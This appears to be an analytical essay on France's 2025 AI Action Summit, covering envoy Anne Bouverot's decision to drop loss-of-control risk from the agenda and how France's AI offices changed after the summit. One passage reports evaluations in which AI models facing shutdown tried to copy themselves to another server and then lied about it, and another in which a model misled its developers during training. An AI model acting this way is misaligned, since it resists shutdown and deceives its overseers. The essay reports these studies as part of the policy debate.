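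Seven months earlier, Pouget (2024) had concluded in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, that France was giving less priority to the risks discussed at Bletchley. Pouget was more sympathetic than Russell or Miotti. He thought that openness and innovation would appeal to the many countries whose biggest worry about AI was missing out on it, and that France had the influence to make the case. But he warned that France would need to convince other governments it wasn't simply protecting its own would-be champions, and that denying risks it had acknowledged at Bletchley would annoy its allies.

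Some of the organisers' own material supports the critics. The AI Action Summit press kit has four pages on France's strengths in AI, including plentiful nuclear electricity for data centres, before the chapter on the summit itself. In his Grand Palais speech, published by the French public information website Vie publique, Macron presented the summit as an expression of France's belief in progress. Fortune (2025) described his "earnest pitch" for France as a global AI hub. CSIS noted that his description of a European model for AI included intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children, but left out fundamental rights and trustworthy AI, on which the European Commission had built its policy.

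Bouverot replied that France was "broadening the conversation". AI could also disrupt jobs and harm the environment, and safety was still one of five themes. Even the British organisers hadn't wanted to discuss only extreme risks, so her reply is a fair answer to a view they didn't hold. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives, told MPs that he counted bias and discrimination as safety risks, and one Bletchley round table began with a demonstration of a model giving less ambitious advice to people who seemed to be working class.

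But France also left out of the Paris agenda the possibility that an AI system could escape human control, which had been on the agenda at Bletchley. Sessions on different themes ran in parallel, so participants had to choose between them. Markus Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggested combining the old subject with the new ones by having countries that received help with AI promise in return to follow good safety practice. France could therefore have run a broad programme without neglecting the most serious risks.

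Yoshua Bengio was more measured than Russell or Miotti. He said he completely embraced the organisers' wish to help poorer countries benefit from AI, and he saw no need to choose between that and work on extreme risks. He was harsher after the summit, saying in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) that the science called for leaders to take major risks much more seriously and that the summit had missed this opportunity. In the same article, Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, was confident that the right people were discussing safety in Paris, even if the official results showed little progress.

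Others welcomed the change. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, thought talk of existential harm gave policymakers little they could act on. A commentator in Tech Policy Press argued that politicians had adopted "AI safety" as a conveniently vague term because they were embarrassed to endorse fears of human extinction and afraid to dismiss them.

### "No evidence of that risk today"

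Bouverot deliberately left loss of control off the agenda. "There's no evidence of that risk today," she said before the summit. She thought the Bletchley meeting had taken place in "a bit of a science fiction moment", when ChatGPT had captured the public's imagination. She made the same comparison at the opening in Paris and said it was time to move on to "the real world of application of AI", according to China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025). Banners in the main hall promoted "Science, not Science Fiction", according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI.

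Russell and Bengio thought recent research contradicted her. In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, put several of them in a fictional scenario where they faced shutdown. Some, including OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude, tried to copy themselves to another server. When the researchers asked why, the models sometimes gave deceptive answers, and often kept doing so when confronted. The same month, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research showed a version of Claude strategically misleading its developers during training. Russell said that what people had been writing about for ten years was now happening. Bengio saw signs that models were developing self-preservation goals.

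These experiments did not show a model escaping. Apollo had invented its scenario, and the attempts at copying failed. Bouverot was right if she meant that no AI system had come close to escaping its operators, but wrong if she meant that researchers had found nothing pointing in that direction. They had found such evidence by December, two months before the summit opened.

Bouverot and Bengio also disagreed about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. Bengio appealed to the precautionary principle, which says that states should guard against a sufficiently grave danger even when scientists have not agreed on it. Governments have applied it in environmental declarations and to human cloning. Bouverot wanted to work from "the level of scientific consensus, whatever level of consensus is reached". Experts disagreed widely about loss of control, so her approach left the summit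 little to do about it, whereas under Bengio's the disagreement did not justify delay. Bouverot's approach suits a host who needs many governments to agree, but it works badly for a danger that may develop before scientists reach a consensus.

### No new promises from companies

Voluntary commitments by companies had been the main practical result of the earlier safety summits. In July 2024 Bouverot ruled out new ones and told the Washington AI Network that, after two summits, it was time to move to concrete action. Shortly before the summit she said that companies already had "quite a lot of commitments" and that Paris would try to make these compatible with each other and with regulation.

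Anderljung wanted more companies to sign the Seoul commitments, especially in China, where only Zhipu had signed. But he agreed with Bouverot that checking on the commitments mattered, and said that commitments without follow-up "might just be empty words". Her position was therefore reasonable, provided that France did the checking. The press kit promised that the summit would "take stock" of what companies had agreed to.

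Many of the companies that signed commitments in Seoul had complied by February, according to CSIS, but none presented its safety framework at the summit. They used the stage to show new products. RUSI's article on the "safety winter" also notes that the summit programme included no follow-up from these companies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who had expected Paris to continue the Bletchley process, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that participating organisations had hurriedly arranged their own presentations of the frameworks in hotels around the city. He added that the organisers had relegated discussion of Bengio's International AI Safety Report to a back room.

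Bouverot's replies answer this criticism less well than the others, because she had offered a review of old promises as the alternative to new ones. The trust working group did look at existing commitments, but companies have much less to fear from a working group than from having to explain themselves in front of dozens of governments. The summit was a rare chance to make them do that.

The AI Action Summit statement has a paragraph on "Trust and Safety", so CSIS slightly overstated its case in suggesting that safety had disappeared from the official documents. The paragraph praises the Bletchley and Seoul meetings and notes the voluntary commitments made there, but the only further work it promises concerns transparency and the reliability of information.

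### How the other hosts organised their summits

If leadership from the top had caused the change, the British summit should have looked more like the French one.

| Summit | Who ran the preparations | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | The prime minister's two representatives, with the technology department | Main subject |
| Seoul, 2024 | South Korea, with Britain as co-host | One of three priorities |
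| Paris, 2025 | The president's special envoy, with a temporary secretariat and the foreign ministry | Part of one theme in five |
| New Delhi, 2026 | The electronics and IT ministry | Not in the title, "AI Impact Summit" |

The British and French arrangements were very similar. Sunak and Macron each gave the job to people from outside government and had them speak on his behalf. Clifford ran a company that invests in start-ups, and the UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced* described him as one of very few people from the private sector to get such a diplomatic role. Jonathan Black, the other representative, had prepared G7 and G20 summits and been deputy national security adviser. Like Bouverot, they relied on a ministry. The UK government's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) lists his position as an appointment in the technology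 department, from 1 August to 2 November 2023. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI, also led the British approach to the summit, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, and was one of Britain's lead negotiators for Seoul.

Sunak wanted a summit about safety and his representatives prepared one, so an envoy from business with a direct line to the country's leader does not automatically produce a trade fair. Britain also had a commercial motive. When the government announced the two representatives' appointments, it promised that the summit would help cement the country's position as "the home of safe innovation" and gave figures for the size of its AI industry. Like France, Britain used its summit to advertise itself, but it chose to emphasise safety.

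One difference in the British arrangements probably did matter. About six months before the Bletchley summit, the technology department began building a team of specialists to test advanced models. The team, which became the AI Safety Institute, had £100 million to spend over two financial years. Its researchers opened each round table with their early findings. A week after the summit, the senior official Emran Mian told a parliamentary committee that this work had helped drive the conversation (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). People whose job was to look for dangerous abilities in models therefore had a guaranteed place on the programme. In Paris, safety depended on a theme lead with a background in cybersecurity, which was the subject the theme covered best.

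The South Korean and Indian summits don't fit the idea that presidential control shaped the priorities either. The Seoul meeting, co-hosted by Sunak's government, had already put innovation and inclusivity beside safety. India put a ministry in charge of its summit, but "safety" still did not return to the title. However, four summits in little more than two years can't settle the question, because the date changed along with the host, and a general loss of interest in safety would have produced much the same table.

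At the same parliamentary hearing, an MP asked whether the Korean and French meetings would be about safety or about AI in general. Clifford replied that the hosts would decide, but that Britain had pitched the meetings as AI safety summits and the hosts had accepted on that basis. By the following May, France had changed the summit's name and settled on five themes.

### Macron's economic policy

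French AI policy before the summit explains the new priorities better than the role of the envoy's office does. Pouget notes that Macron had promoted openness in AI since 2018, and for at least a decade French governments had treated open-source software as a way to depend less on foreign companies. In the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France tried to weaken the rules for powerful models and nearly caused the whole law to fail. Mistral, the French start-up that had become Europe's leading developer of such models, also lobbied for softer rules.

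The French government had resisted binding obligations in Brussels, so it was unlikely to seek new ones at the Paris summit. The same policy explains the Business Day and the investment announcements. It is a weaker explanation for the coalition on sustainable AI and for Current AI, the public-interest foundation, although a fund for open models and data suits a country that wants alternatives to the American companies.

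### Bouverot's own views

Bouverot had taken a position on these questions before she became envoy. Pouget reads the AI Commission's report as largely dismissing the risks from frontier models as hype. The report suggested that established companies gained from warnings about these risks, because safety rules would keep out smaller competitors. The commission was especially suspicious of an American order that required cloud providers to report foreigners who trained powerful models. It called the order an attempt to slow foreign AI, help economic espionage and reinforce American domination.

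The commission's membership makes this less surprising. According to the guide *Introduction to French AI Policy*, it included Arthur Mensch, the founder of Mistral and a noted sceptic of catastrophic risk, and Cédric O, a former digital minister who had invested in Mistral and worked to loosen the AI Act's rules. Martin Tisné, who later led the summit's public interest theme, was also a member. *Counter Expertise to the AI Commission Report Executive Summary*, a hostile reply to the commission, says the commission mocked warnings about existential risk and confused a Center for AI Safety statement signed by hundreds of experts with another organisation's open letter.

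The envoy's views must have affected the details. An envoy who took loss of control more seriously could have given Bengio's report a better room, or asked a few companies to explain their frameworks on stage, without interfering with anything Macron wanted. But it is hard to treat her views as a separate cause, because Macron's office must have known roughly what she thought when it offered her the post, and he may have chosen her partly because they agreed.

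### What developing countries wanted

The organisers also attributed their priorities to what the press kit calls "strong demand" from emerging and developing countries for access to AI and for skills. They were defending their own programme, so what Clifford told British MPs is better evidence. He said the difference between "AI takers and AI makers" had come up a lot at Bletchley. Only a handful of companies in a few countries could afford to train the largest models, and participants wanted to know what that meant for everyone else.

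The demand was therefore real and older than the French preparations. It is a good explanation for the foundation, the large guest list and India's prominence. It doesn't explain why safety received so little attention, since a country without AI companies has at least as much reason as France to want someone to check models built elsewhere. It also doesn't explain the business day at Station F, which developing countries did not ask for. The public consultation offers little support for the organisers' priorities either, because its participants favoured closer monitoring of AI and stronger laws.

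### A change in the international debate

Bouverot denied that France had changed the subject by itself. "We didn't make that change in the global discourse," she said, adding that she was happy with it. Resistance to Bletchley's agenda had begun early. On the opening day of the Bletchley summit, Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, asked in London whether losing health cover because of a faulty algorithm was not existential for the patient. Within days, *Bletchley Park AI Summit* (2023), from the French international affairs think tank IRIS, objected that the organisers had concentrated on the most extreme risks when many other problems, such as unreliable models and manipulation, needed attention.

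By February 2025 leading politicians had moved much further away from safety. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not safety. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was friendlier. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, she called Paris the third summit on AI safety, but welcomed its focus on action as exactly what was needed. Within days, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, noted the change in an article and regretted that safety had been demoted to "an afterthought".

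Much of this came too late to have caused the French programme, whose five themes were set eight months before Donald Trump returned to office. Washington may still have influenced the leaders' statement. Ó hÉigeartaigh mentions a report in *The Times* that the Americans did not want it to refer to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The final text covers the environment and the UN. If the report is correct, the French refused those two conditions and agreed only to leave out existential risk, which they had least reason to resist.

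Bengio said that business people believed the conversation had moved on from systems escaping control, while scientists were becoming more worried about it. France followed the business view. It also contributed to the shift because, as host of the only regular summit on AI safety, it had told governments and companies months in advance that they would be discussing other subjects.

### Would a ministry have done it differently?

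The economy ministry, which housed the national AI coordinator, was the most likely alternative organiser. It would probably have given at least as much attention to French companies and perhaps less to work, culture and the environment. Because its diplomats would have to keep dealing with the other signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, the foreign ministry might have stayed closer to what France had agreed with Britain, although it would still have been working for the same president.

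The presidency's control affected the summit's scale and attendance more than its priorities. Macron could invite heads of state and company bosses to the same dinner and present the €109 billion investment plan himself. A minister could have published the same list of projects, but would have struggled to persuade investors to delay their announcements until the summit.

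## What became of the envoy's role after the summit?

Bouverot remained Macron's envoy after the summit ended on 11 February 2025. He had asked her to organise only that event, but by 2026 her title covered artificial intelligence in general. By then she had also taken on a second public post, and Clara Chappaz, the minister who had shared the summit's public work with her, had become an ambassador covering a very similar field.

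### From envoy for the summit to envoy for AI

Bouverot kept the title of summit envoy for several months after the event. On 13 May 2025 she met privately with members of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique to discuss the summit's results and what might follow from them. The think tank's *"OFF-The-Record Meeting" with Anne Bouverot* (2025) still presents her as the envoy for the AI Action Summit. She had the same title in June, and on 5 July when she spoke at the Rencontres Économiques, an annual economics conference in the south of France.

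The broader title appears in November, when The Tribune's *2026 will be year of French-Indian innovation* (2025), an Indian news agency report, calls her France's special envoy for AI. The press had used that shorthand even before the summit, so the report is weak evidence of a formal change. The Tokyo Forum's 2026 biography gives her title as special envoy of the president of France for artificial intelligence. This is better evidence, because speakers usually supply or approve such texts. The OECD's profile of her adviser, Constance Mickiewicz, uses almost the same title and mentions a "Special Envoy Office".

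The change therefore probably came in the second half of 2025. It may have come a little earlier, since conference organisers often copy old biographies. An undated World Economic Forum profile still ties her to the summit.

The change of title from summit envoy to AI envoy matters because the role no longer has a natural end date. A renewed mission letter would show when Macron widened the task and what he added to it. Conference biographies aren't enough to establish either point, or whether he set a new term or simply let her continue.

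### The Council for AI and Digital Technology

On 12 June 2025, at the Vivatech fair, Chappaz announced a new advisory council on AI and digital technology. Bouverot would co-chair it with Guillaume Poupard, who had led the summit's work on trust. According to ActuIA's *The National Council for AI and Digital Technology Takes Over from CNNum*, they replaced Françoise Mercadal-Delasalles and Gilles Babinet, who had chaired the National Digital Council. The government formed the new council by rebuilding the older one, which dated from 2011, around AI.

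A decree published on 4 September 2025 made the change official. The prime minister appoints most of CIANum's members, and the presidents of the two houses of parliament choose the parliamentarians. The council's picture list, *Trombinoscope*, shows 17 people, including the co-chairs and four members of parliament. The others include François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning tests for AI; Gabriel Hubert, a co-founder of the AI company Dust; and Sébastien Soriano, a former telecoms regulator.

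This post has a legal text, a term from 2025 to 2027 and a published programme, none of which was public for Bouverot's job as envoy. Under CIANum's *Note d'intention*, the council is to study how AI changes the economy and work, respond to public worries about matters such as children's safety online, and argue for digital technology that is inclusive and sustainable. It can publish reports and make proposals, but it has no power to make decisions. Its general secretariat belongs to the economy ministry's Direction générale des entreprises and is separate from the summit's office of the same name.

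The council describes itself as independent, although it is attached to the minister for AI. Bouverot's two posts make that independence harder to judge, because as envoy she speaks for Macron, while as co-chair she may have to criticise policies he supports. When the council agrees with the Élysée, outsiders have reason to question how freely it reached that view. A careful person could still do both jobs, and the 16 other members can object if she leans too far towards the president.

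The report on generative AI and vulnerable users shows how close the council can be to the presidency. The Élysée's *Remise du rapport de la Commission d'experts « IA générative et vulnérabilités »* (10 November 2026) presents the work as an extension of Macron's thinking about digital technology and democracy. Serena Villata, an AI researcher and council member, led the nine experts together with two psychiatrists, Raphaël Gaillard and Amine Benyamina. They held 55 hearings on the dangers of chatbots, AI companions and toys containing AI, and made 18 recommendations. The council had already listed child protection as a priority in its programme, so it may well have chosen the subject itself. But the presidency announced the results, even though the council formally belongs to a minister.

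Bouverot still advises companies, according to her Tokyo Forum biography. This matters more than it did before the summit, when her role was temporary and might have let her influence who appeared at one event. In her present position she can influence national policy until at least 2027, and companies have an interest in almost everything the council studies.

### A minister becomes ambassador

Chappaz left the government in the reshuffle of 5 October 2025. A decree of 10 December made her ambassador for digital affairs and AI, according to ActuIA's *Clara Chappaz*. She succeeded Henri Verdier, who had led the summit's work on global governance. Verdier now runs the Inria Foundation, part of France's national computer science institute, according to Open Government Partnership's *Henri Verdier*.

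The new title added AI to a post that had covered it in practice for years. The appointment also gave the foreign ministry a well-known former minister who had met many of her foreign counterparts during the summit preparations. But the New Delhi summit was only two months away, and France was about to replace the diplomat who knew the governance negotiations best.

According to a biography by the event organiser Paris Blockchain Week, Clara Chappaz, as ambassador, leads France's positions in negotiations at the G7, the G20, the United Nations and the OECD, and represents the country at technology summits, including the one in India. She no longer makes domestic policy, as she did when she was a minister.

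### Who speaks for France on AI abroad?

By 2026 at least five people could claim to speak for France on AI abroad:

| Who | Attached to | Main part in AI diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| President Macron | Élysée | Dealing with other leaders and launching initiatives |
| Anne Bouverot, special envoy | Élysée, with staff at the foreign ministry | Representing the president on AI |
| Clara Chappaz, ambassador | Foreign ministry | Negotiations and summits on digital affairs and AI |
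| The foreign minister | Government | Speaking for the government, including at the UN |
| The minister delegate for AI | Economy ministry | Meetings of European digital ministers |

The envoy's role overlaps most with the ambassador's. One plausible division is that Bouverot deals with leaders' offices and company heads while Chappaz handles formal negotiations, but the boundary is unclear. Mickiewicz, the envoy's adviser, sits on an OECD expert group on trustworthy AI investment, and the OECD is also on the ambassador's list. Both Bouverot and Chappaz have reason to attend any large AI summit. The two offices can at least settle such matters easily, since Mickiewicz works at the foreign ministry, where Chappaz is based, but foreign governments may find it harder to know which of the two women to contact.

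Bouverot was promoting the New Delhi summit before Chappaz became ambassador. The Tribune reported that on 6 November 2025 she told the Indian agency ANI that 2026 would be the year of French-Indian innovation. Her job was different from the one she had done for Paris because India's electronics ministry was organising the meeting. A French envoy could encourage cooperation and help prepare the French president's part in the summit, but she did not control the programme.

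France held the G7 presidency in the same year, and ActuIA puts both the Indian summit and the G7 on Chappaz's agenda. Bouverot's Tokyo Forum biography credits her with organising the Paris summit and contributing to "international discussions" on AI governance, but doesn't mention New Delhi or the G7. If she had run France's preparations for either, it would probably say so. But short biographies leave out a good deal, and she may have done important work without being in charge.

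On some occasions neither of them has been France's main voice. In October 2026 the foreign minister spoke on AI at the UN Security Council (Puel, 2026, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle*). The following month Macron took the lead. He invited researchers, practitioners and business people to the Élysée on 9 November to discuss AI safety and security (both *sécurité* in French), according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026).

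On the same day, the Élysée published a Paris Call on the subject. Six countries and ten companies signed it, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised outside testing of AI systems "where appropriate" but set no deadlines. This was a considerable change for the presidency, because the 2025 summit had sought no new safety promises from companies. The call also shows that Macron could still take charge of the subject when he wanted to, whatever titles his envoy and ambassador held.

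### The general secretariat and its staff

Less is recorded about what became of the summit's general secretariat than about its envoy. Chloé Goupille was still using the title of secretary general in May 2025. It is unclear when the office closed, but closing it would not have been difficult, since officials on loan from ministries, such as its budget adviser Vincent Divry, still had posts there. Some administrative work must have continued for longer, because in December 2025 the government was still moving money between ministries to pay for the summit.

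Mickiewicz, who had negotiated the leaders' statement, is the clearest example of someone who kept working on the subject. The OECD profile dates her summit work to "last year", so the profile was probably written in 2026. When the next summit took place, the envoy therefore still had access to at least one person who knew which governments had objected to which words.

One adviser could not replace the whole office. The secretariat's practical knowledge, such as how to allocate places or arrange visits by dozens of delegations, was useful mainly to India, the next host. France instead needed people who remembered what governments and companies had promised.

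### What parliament and the auditors thought

Parliament discussed the summit again on 18 March 2025, when Chappaz appeared before the foreign affairs committee. Laetitia Saint-Paul, who chaired the session, welcomed the statement signed by about sixty countries but thought the American and British refusals had weakened it somewhat. Chappaz called the summit an immense success and a first step, and said France still hoped to win Britain over.

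The deputies asked mostly about data centres, cyberattacks, foreign interference and the use of AI in farming or public services, and barely examined how the summit had been run. Céline Calvez, from Macron's party, said that more than a hundred countries had signed the statement, confusing the number that attended with the number that signed. Chappaz answered her question about culture without correcting the figure.

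The sharpest criticism concerned the €109 billion of investment. Arnaud Le Gall, of La France insoumise, argued that announcing mostly private money was not a strategy. He pointed out that an Emirati fund behind the largest French project was also involved in Stargate, the American data centre plan, and asked for guarantees that the projects would stay separate. Chappaz replied that France needed the computing power and should not focus on who was paying for it, but gave no guarantee.

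When asked about terrorism and organised crime, she also told the committee that the summit had put safety at the heart of the discussion, even though it was not called a safety summit. She may have meant protection against criminals. If she also meant loss of control over AI, her claim is hard to reconcile with the programme, which left that subject out.

The Cour des comptes was just as positive about the event in November 2025. Its auditors wrote that the summit's success had confirmed France's leading role in international AI policy, and listed the texts and projects that came out of it, including a declaration on human control of AI weapons and an observatory of AI's energy use under the International Energy Agency. But they gave the summit only about half a page of a long report on national strategy, and did not assess there whether the envoy, the secretariat and the working groups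 had been a good way to prepare it. They also did their fieldwork between March and May 2025, too early to know whether the promises would be kept. Their praise is therefore useful evidence of the summit's reputation in the French state, but not of how well it was organised.

### Who had to keep the promises?

Saint-Paul asked Chappaz how the government would follow up on its commitments. Chappaz described several projects but did not name a person or office responsible for all of them.

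She was most specific about investment. The government had 35 sites available for data centres, new investors had come forward since February, and the Assemblée nationale was about to debate a bill that would make building easier. An economy minister had the staff and a strong reason to pursue these promises. Some of the international projects had their own organisations. Current AI could manage its own money, and the International Energy Agency could run the energy observatory. No organisation was responsible for the general promises in the leaders' statement, so a government that ignored them would not have to explain itself to anyone specific.

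Bouverot was the obvious person to track the whole list because she had helped put it together, but her new council was not set up to do so. The council's statement of intent, which covers its entire term, does not mention the summit.

The auditors recommended that the government carry out its commitments on trustworthy and energy-efficient AI, including the international ones. They addressed this recommendation to the prime minister, three ministries and the research institute Inria, but not to the presidency or its envoy. Each of the five recipients could reasonably expect another to act first.

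By the end of 2025, they wanted to remedy this kind of confusion by replacing the national coordinator with a general secretariat for AI under the prime minister. The new body would have its own interministerial staff, control the AI budget and have authority over the other public bodies involved. It would also take over the council that Bouverot co-chairs, with separate groups for users, developers, evaluators and people studying AI's future effects.

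The proposal would move the main responsibility for AI policy from a small office in the economy ministry to the prime minister. The envoy's role could continue, since a president can always appoint a personal representative. But the proposal would give parliament one office to question about the summit's promises, which an envoy who answers only to the president could not provide.

Deputies were still comparing announcements with results in 2026. *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, Valentin's written question to the minister delegate for AI, contrasted the €109 billion from the summit and a further €655 million announced that June with the auditors' finding that the state had neglected several essential priorities.
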